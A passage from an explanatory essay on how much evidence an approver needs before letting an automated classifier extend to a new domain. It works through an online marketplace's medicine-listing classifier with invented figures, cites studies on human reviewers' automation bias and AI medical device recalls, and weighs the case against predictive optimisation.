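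A direct test on the new domain counts for more than the held-out results, but the approver can still use those results to check whether the test was fair. If the classifier had no medicine labels in training, yet its recall is 97% on medicines and only 68% on held-out supplements (invented figures), the pharmacists may have collected mainly obvious violations for the test.

The direct test should also report separate results for the groups that the extension affects. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that only half of the devices had clinical performance studies reported at the time of approval. Fewer than a third of those studies gave results by sex, and only a quarter addressed age groups. The marketplace could report results by the language of the listing as well as by type of drug.

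### Figures that look like test results

Operators often have other figures available, such as data collected for monitoring or legal reporting. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against treating such data as a measure of how well a system works. One of their examples is California's reports on self-driving tests, which listed each company's mileage and "disengagements", the times a car left self-driving mode. A company that tested on quiet roads could report fewer disengagements than one that tested in city traffic, even if its cars drove worse.

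The marketplace could make the same mistake with appeals. Suppose sellers successfully appeal against 0.4% of removals (an invented figure), and the marketplace presents this as its error rate. Many sellers never appeal, nobody appeals when a forbidden listing stays up, and none of the removals involved medicines. The rate also depends on how strictly the marketplace's own staff judge appeals. A sudden rise may be a useful warning sign, but the rate provides almost no evidence about recall on medicines.

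Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim and working out what data could support it, rather than starting with the data the operator already has. They also point out that the operator usually has both the best data and a stake in the result. Researchers could compare the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars over 7.14 million miles with those of human drivers because they had the company's mileage data. Excluding the operator would make some good tests impossible. An approver can let the marketplace run the test but have outside pharmacists draw and label part of the sample.

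Neither paper shows that its approach leads to better decisions. Lin and colleagues base their argument on a single industry and present no new measurements, and Mukundan and colleagues say their proposal still needs testing.

### How much evidence to ask for

No single accuracy threshold suits every extension. Mukundan and colleagues say the evidence required should depend on how serious the errors are, who suffers them, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the alternatives are.

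| Extension | Worst likely error | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden chairs, automatic removal | A seller loses a few days' sales | Yes, on appeal | Held-out results and a small direct test |
| Medicines, sorting for human review | A reviewer trusts the system and passes a counterfeit | Not once someone has taken it | A direct test of the system and reviewers together, then a silent trial |
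| Medicines, automatic removal | A counterfeit goes on sale without a human check | Not once someone has taken it | The whole file, an outside assessor and a release in steps |
| Loans to sellers | A sound business closes after a refusal | Rarely | The whole file, and evidence that the decisions improve outcomes |

The approver can also apply different standards to the two kinds of error within one system. It may be enough for the measured rate to meet the limit if an error is easy to reverse, but otherwise the whole 95% interval should meet it. Suppose the minimum recall is 85% and the test has 200 forbidden listings. A system that catches 170 has a measured recall of exactly 85%, but its true recall could plausibly be 79%. The system has to catch about 180 for the whole interval to be above 85%.

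Withdrawal conditions should be stricter for serious errors too. The approval for medicines might end if an audit finds recall below the minimum, if the developers retrain the classifier, if the law changes, or after 12 months without new evidence. The file should also explain how the marketplace will correct past decisions after it discovers a fault, for example by restoring lawful listings and rechecking approved ones. If the approval covers only medicines sold without a prescription, the software should block automated decisions on others, because staff may never read a restriction that appears only in the file.

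### Deciding on medicines

Suppose the marketplace has retrained its classifier and wants permission to remove medicine listings automatically. Because a missed counterfeit could kill someone, the marketplace raises the minimum recall in its claim to 85% and keeps the 2% limit on false positives. Pharmacists then label new listings that were not used in the retraining.

| Invented figures | Required | Result | 95% interval |
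|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | At least 85% | 150 of 200, or 75% | 69% to 80% |
| False positive rate | At most 2% | 60 of 1,000, or 6% | 5% to 8% |

The system misses both limits, and this is unlikely to be due to chance because even the favourable end of each interval misses its limit. The marketplace cannot fix both problems by moving the threshold, because reducing one kind of error that way would increase the other.

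Precision in the test was 71% (150 of 210), but it was that high only because the pharmacists had collected one forbidden listing for every five lawful ones. If 1% of live medicine listings break the rules and sellers post 50,000 a month, the system would remove 375 forbidden listings and leave 125 on sale. It would also remove 2,970 lawful listings, so only about 11% of its removals would be right.

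The approver should refuse automatic removal. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish evidence that is too weak to support a claim from evidence that contradicts it. When evidence is too weak, the operator can collect more or ask for a narrower use. The medicine results contradict the claim, so labelling another thousand listings to test the same classifier would waste money.

### Sorting listings for human review

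The same results look better if a flag only sends a listing to a human reviewer. The system would flag 6.7% of live medicine listings, including 75% of the forbidden ones. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found a similar pattern on Twitter. Precision was low even among the tweets with the highest scores, which makes automatic removal hard to defend. But about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so reviewers who started there would find them much faster than by reading at random.

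Whether sorting would help the marketplace depends on who checks the flagged listings and what happens to the rest. Suppose moderators currently check every medicine listing, catch 70% of the forbidden ones and wrongly remove 0.5% of the lawful ones. Of the listings the system flags, pharmacists would catch 90% of the forbidden ones and wrongly remove 2% of the lawful ones. The forbidden listings that the system misses are probably harder to recognise, so assume moderators catch only half of those.

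| Process (invented figures, per month) | Forbidden listings removed, of 500 | Lawful listings removed, of 49,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators check everything, as now | 350 | 248 |
| The system removes listings by itself | 375 | 2,970 |
| Pharmacists check flagged listings and nobody checks the rest | 338 | 59 |
| Pharmacists check flagged listings and moderators check the rest | 400 | 292 |

If nobody checked the unflagged listings, the marketplace would save most of its moderators' time but catch fewer forbidden medicines than it does now. Even pharmacists who made no mistakes couldn't raise recall above 75%.

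*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the main US food benefit programme, also supports keeping the ordinary checks. When the simulated AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI-only review and 25 reached it when ordinary review continued alongside. When it flagged all of them, the figures were 21 and 27. The gap narrows as the AI improves but doesn't close, because some types of error remain invisible to the AI. (These results depend on assumed detection rates, so they illustrate the logic and don't predict what a real agency would achieve.)

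With both pharmacists and moderators, the marketplace would catch 50 more forbidden medicines a month than it does now, remove about 44 more lawful listings, and need about 112 hours of pharmacists' time at two minutes per listing. That seems a good trade, because poisoning a buyer is harder to undo than removing a lawful listing, which the seller can appeal. The approver could reasonably allow a trial.

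Recall would still be only 80%, below the 85% the marketplace required for automatic removal. Refusing sorting for that reason alone would be odd, since recall would then stay at 70%. But the marketplace should write a new claim for the combined process before the trial starts. Otherwise it would be lowering its standard to fit the result.

The benefit also depends heavily on the pharmacists. If they caught 77% of the flagged forbidden listings instead of 90%, the combined process would catch no more than the moderators do now.

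### "Human review is enough"

Experiments suggest that reviewers catch many of a system's errors but miss a substantial share, so software may still need thorough testing even if a person confirms every flag.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained people on photographs that face recognition programs would match wrongly. Each person judged 12 pairs of faces, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest security setting and 21% at the strictest. A program makes fewer false matches at a strict setting, but the remaining ones involve people who also look more alike to humans. Reviewers recognised only 67% of the genuine matches.

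At the strictest setting, reviewers' error rates varied nearly twofold among four programs of similar accuracy. Replacing a classifier may therefore change how well reviewers perform, even if the new classifier is just as accurate on its own. The paper's own figures show that the share of false matches people caught fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting, so its claim that detection fell by more than half is overstated.

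Trained reviewers would probably do better, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs. But they didn't tell reviewers what the program had decided, which people in a real workplace often know and which can affect their judgement. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts, including drug sales, under the right provision of German law. Some saw a single suggestion from an AI assistant, with a reason, while others saw arguments for and against several provisions.

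| Share who chose the right provision | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage when they were close to the right answer. Showing arguments on both sides helped a great deal but added about half a minute per decision. Part of the benefit may come from the study's design, because many of the irrelevant provisions had only weak or placeholder arguments, which could have helped people narrow down the choice. The participants were members of the public, so pharmacists might be better at resisting wrong suggestions.

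Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem, though. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), describing the same research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. How often people follow the advice evidently depends on the task, since *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports a much higher rate.

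The marketplace should therefore have pharmacists judge each listing before they see the system's score or reasons. It can measure their accuracy by slipping listings with known answers into the queue. Boredom may be a problem as well. About eight of every nine flagged listings would be lawful, and pharmacists who approve one after another may start to approve by habit. (Edakoth and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own experiment, where most pairs showed different people.)

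### "People make mistakes too"

Software sometimes helps human reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a debt claim meets the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. With the assistant, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%, and reviewing each requirement took over 25% less time. The two accuracy figures imply that unaided reviewers were right about 88% of the time, so the assistant removed nearly half of their errors.

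This is a good argument for comparing an extension with the present process instead of with perfection, but the comparison is still necessary. People still made the decisions in that study, so the result supports the assistant and the reviewer working together and doesn't show that the assistant could decide alone. In the medicine example, automatic removal would catch slightly more forbidden listings than the moderators do, but it would remove 12 times as many lawful ones.

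Human errors also tend to be less uniform than a classifier's. One moderator may miss a disguised listing that another would catch, but a counterfeiter who finds wording that gets past a classifier can reuse it in a thousand listings.

### "Testing delays the benefits"

If an extension would work, every month of testing delays its benefits. In the example above, delaying a successful sorting system by three months would let through 150 forbidden medicines that it would have caught. But three months of automatic removal would have taken down almost 9,000 lawful listings, and nobody knows before the test which of these situations they are in.

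AI medical devices provide some evidence on what happens when testing is limited. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 FDA-cleared devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

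A later study makes the link between clinical testing and recalls look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other features, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% for a typical device without a study and 3.7% for one with a study, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. The data suggest that untested devices fail more often but don't establish that better testing would have prevented the recalls.

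The 2025 study suggests clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data, an approach that would also suit many extensions. For example, the marketplace could get permission to sort medicines for six months, which would lapse unless audits confirmed the expected recall. An approver can also shorten the process when errors are minor and reversible, as with garden chairs. A silent trial causes little delay if the operator starts it while the pharmacists are still labelling the test set.

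### "General-purpose models make category tests unnecessary"

An operator can't keep a category out of a pretrained model's original training, so held-out results are harder to interpret. For example, a large language model has probably processed a great deal of text about medicines, so a held-out category of medicines may not be entirely new to it.

Direct testing matters because, as Mukundan and colleagues stress, a provider's evidence of general ability doesn't show that a system works in a particular workflow. They cite an experiment with 1,298 people that tested chatbots on ten medical scenarios. The chatbots did well alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources. Some users left out important information, and some didn't follow good advice. In another study they cite, doctors judged 5% to 13% of answers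 to patients' questions unsafe, depending on which of four chatbots gave them. An operator choosing among such models would need its own test to find out which is safest for its purpose.

Specialised products also need local tests. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes commercial moderation services that wrongly flagged some harmless content and missed some hate speech. Newer models may do better, but the marketplace can check this with fairly little work, since the pharmacists only have to label the test set and the examples used to refine the prompt.

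### "Some systems should not be extended at all"

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) discuss systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then use the prediction to make decisions about that person, such as whether to grant bail, a job or a loan. They argue that people should treat every such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven common flaws.

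The approach has seven flaws. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, and developers predict something easy to measure instead of what matters. Training data rarely match the place where the system is used, nobody can predict people's lives very accurately, and performance differs between groups. People can't effectively challenge decisions, and they learn to game the system. The researchers found 47 possible examples of such systems and examined eight of the most influential. In a later version of the paper, Wang and colleagues say that these concerns cause the approach "to fail on its own terms".

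A direct test could reveal some of these flaws. The Public Safety Assessment, which helps American courts decide whom to detain before trial, was built on data from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the tool overstated the risk and courts detained too many people. Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before an outside study measured an AUC of 0.63. Each court or hospital could have found the problem by testing the tool on its own past cases.

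Accuracy tests can't show whether a prediction justifies a decision. Mukundan and colleagues imagine an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. Its managers describe these applicants as lacking diligence. Even a very accurate model wouldn't show that the applicants are lazy or that rejecting them improves hiring. The past data also cover only people the employer hired. Mukundan and colleagues would have the employer drop the claim about character and withhold automatic rejection until it has evidence that rejection improves hiring and that the predictions hold for people beyond its past hires. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, similarly want institutions to ask whether a predictive task is legitimate before they build the tool.

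The case against all such systems is less convincing. Wang and colleagues chose especially influential examples, and they had only partial evidence for some of the flaws. Without the software, judges and recruiters would still make uncertain predictions, often from poor information. But it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer, just as an operator must supply the evidence for the file.

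The argument would apply to seller loans and to California's prison risk tool, but not to the marketplace's classifier, which judges whether a listing breaks a rule now and doesn't forecast what the seller will do. If California extended its tool to a new group of prisoners, a direct test could show how well it predicts their arrests, but not whether keeping high scorers out of re-entry programmes makes anyone safer. To find that out, the corrections department would have to compare prisoners just above the cut-off with those just below it, and see whether the ones who got a place were arrested less often than expected from their scores.
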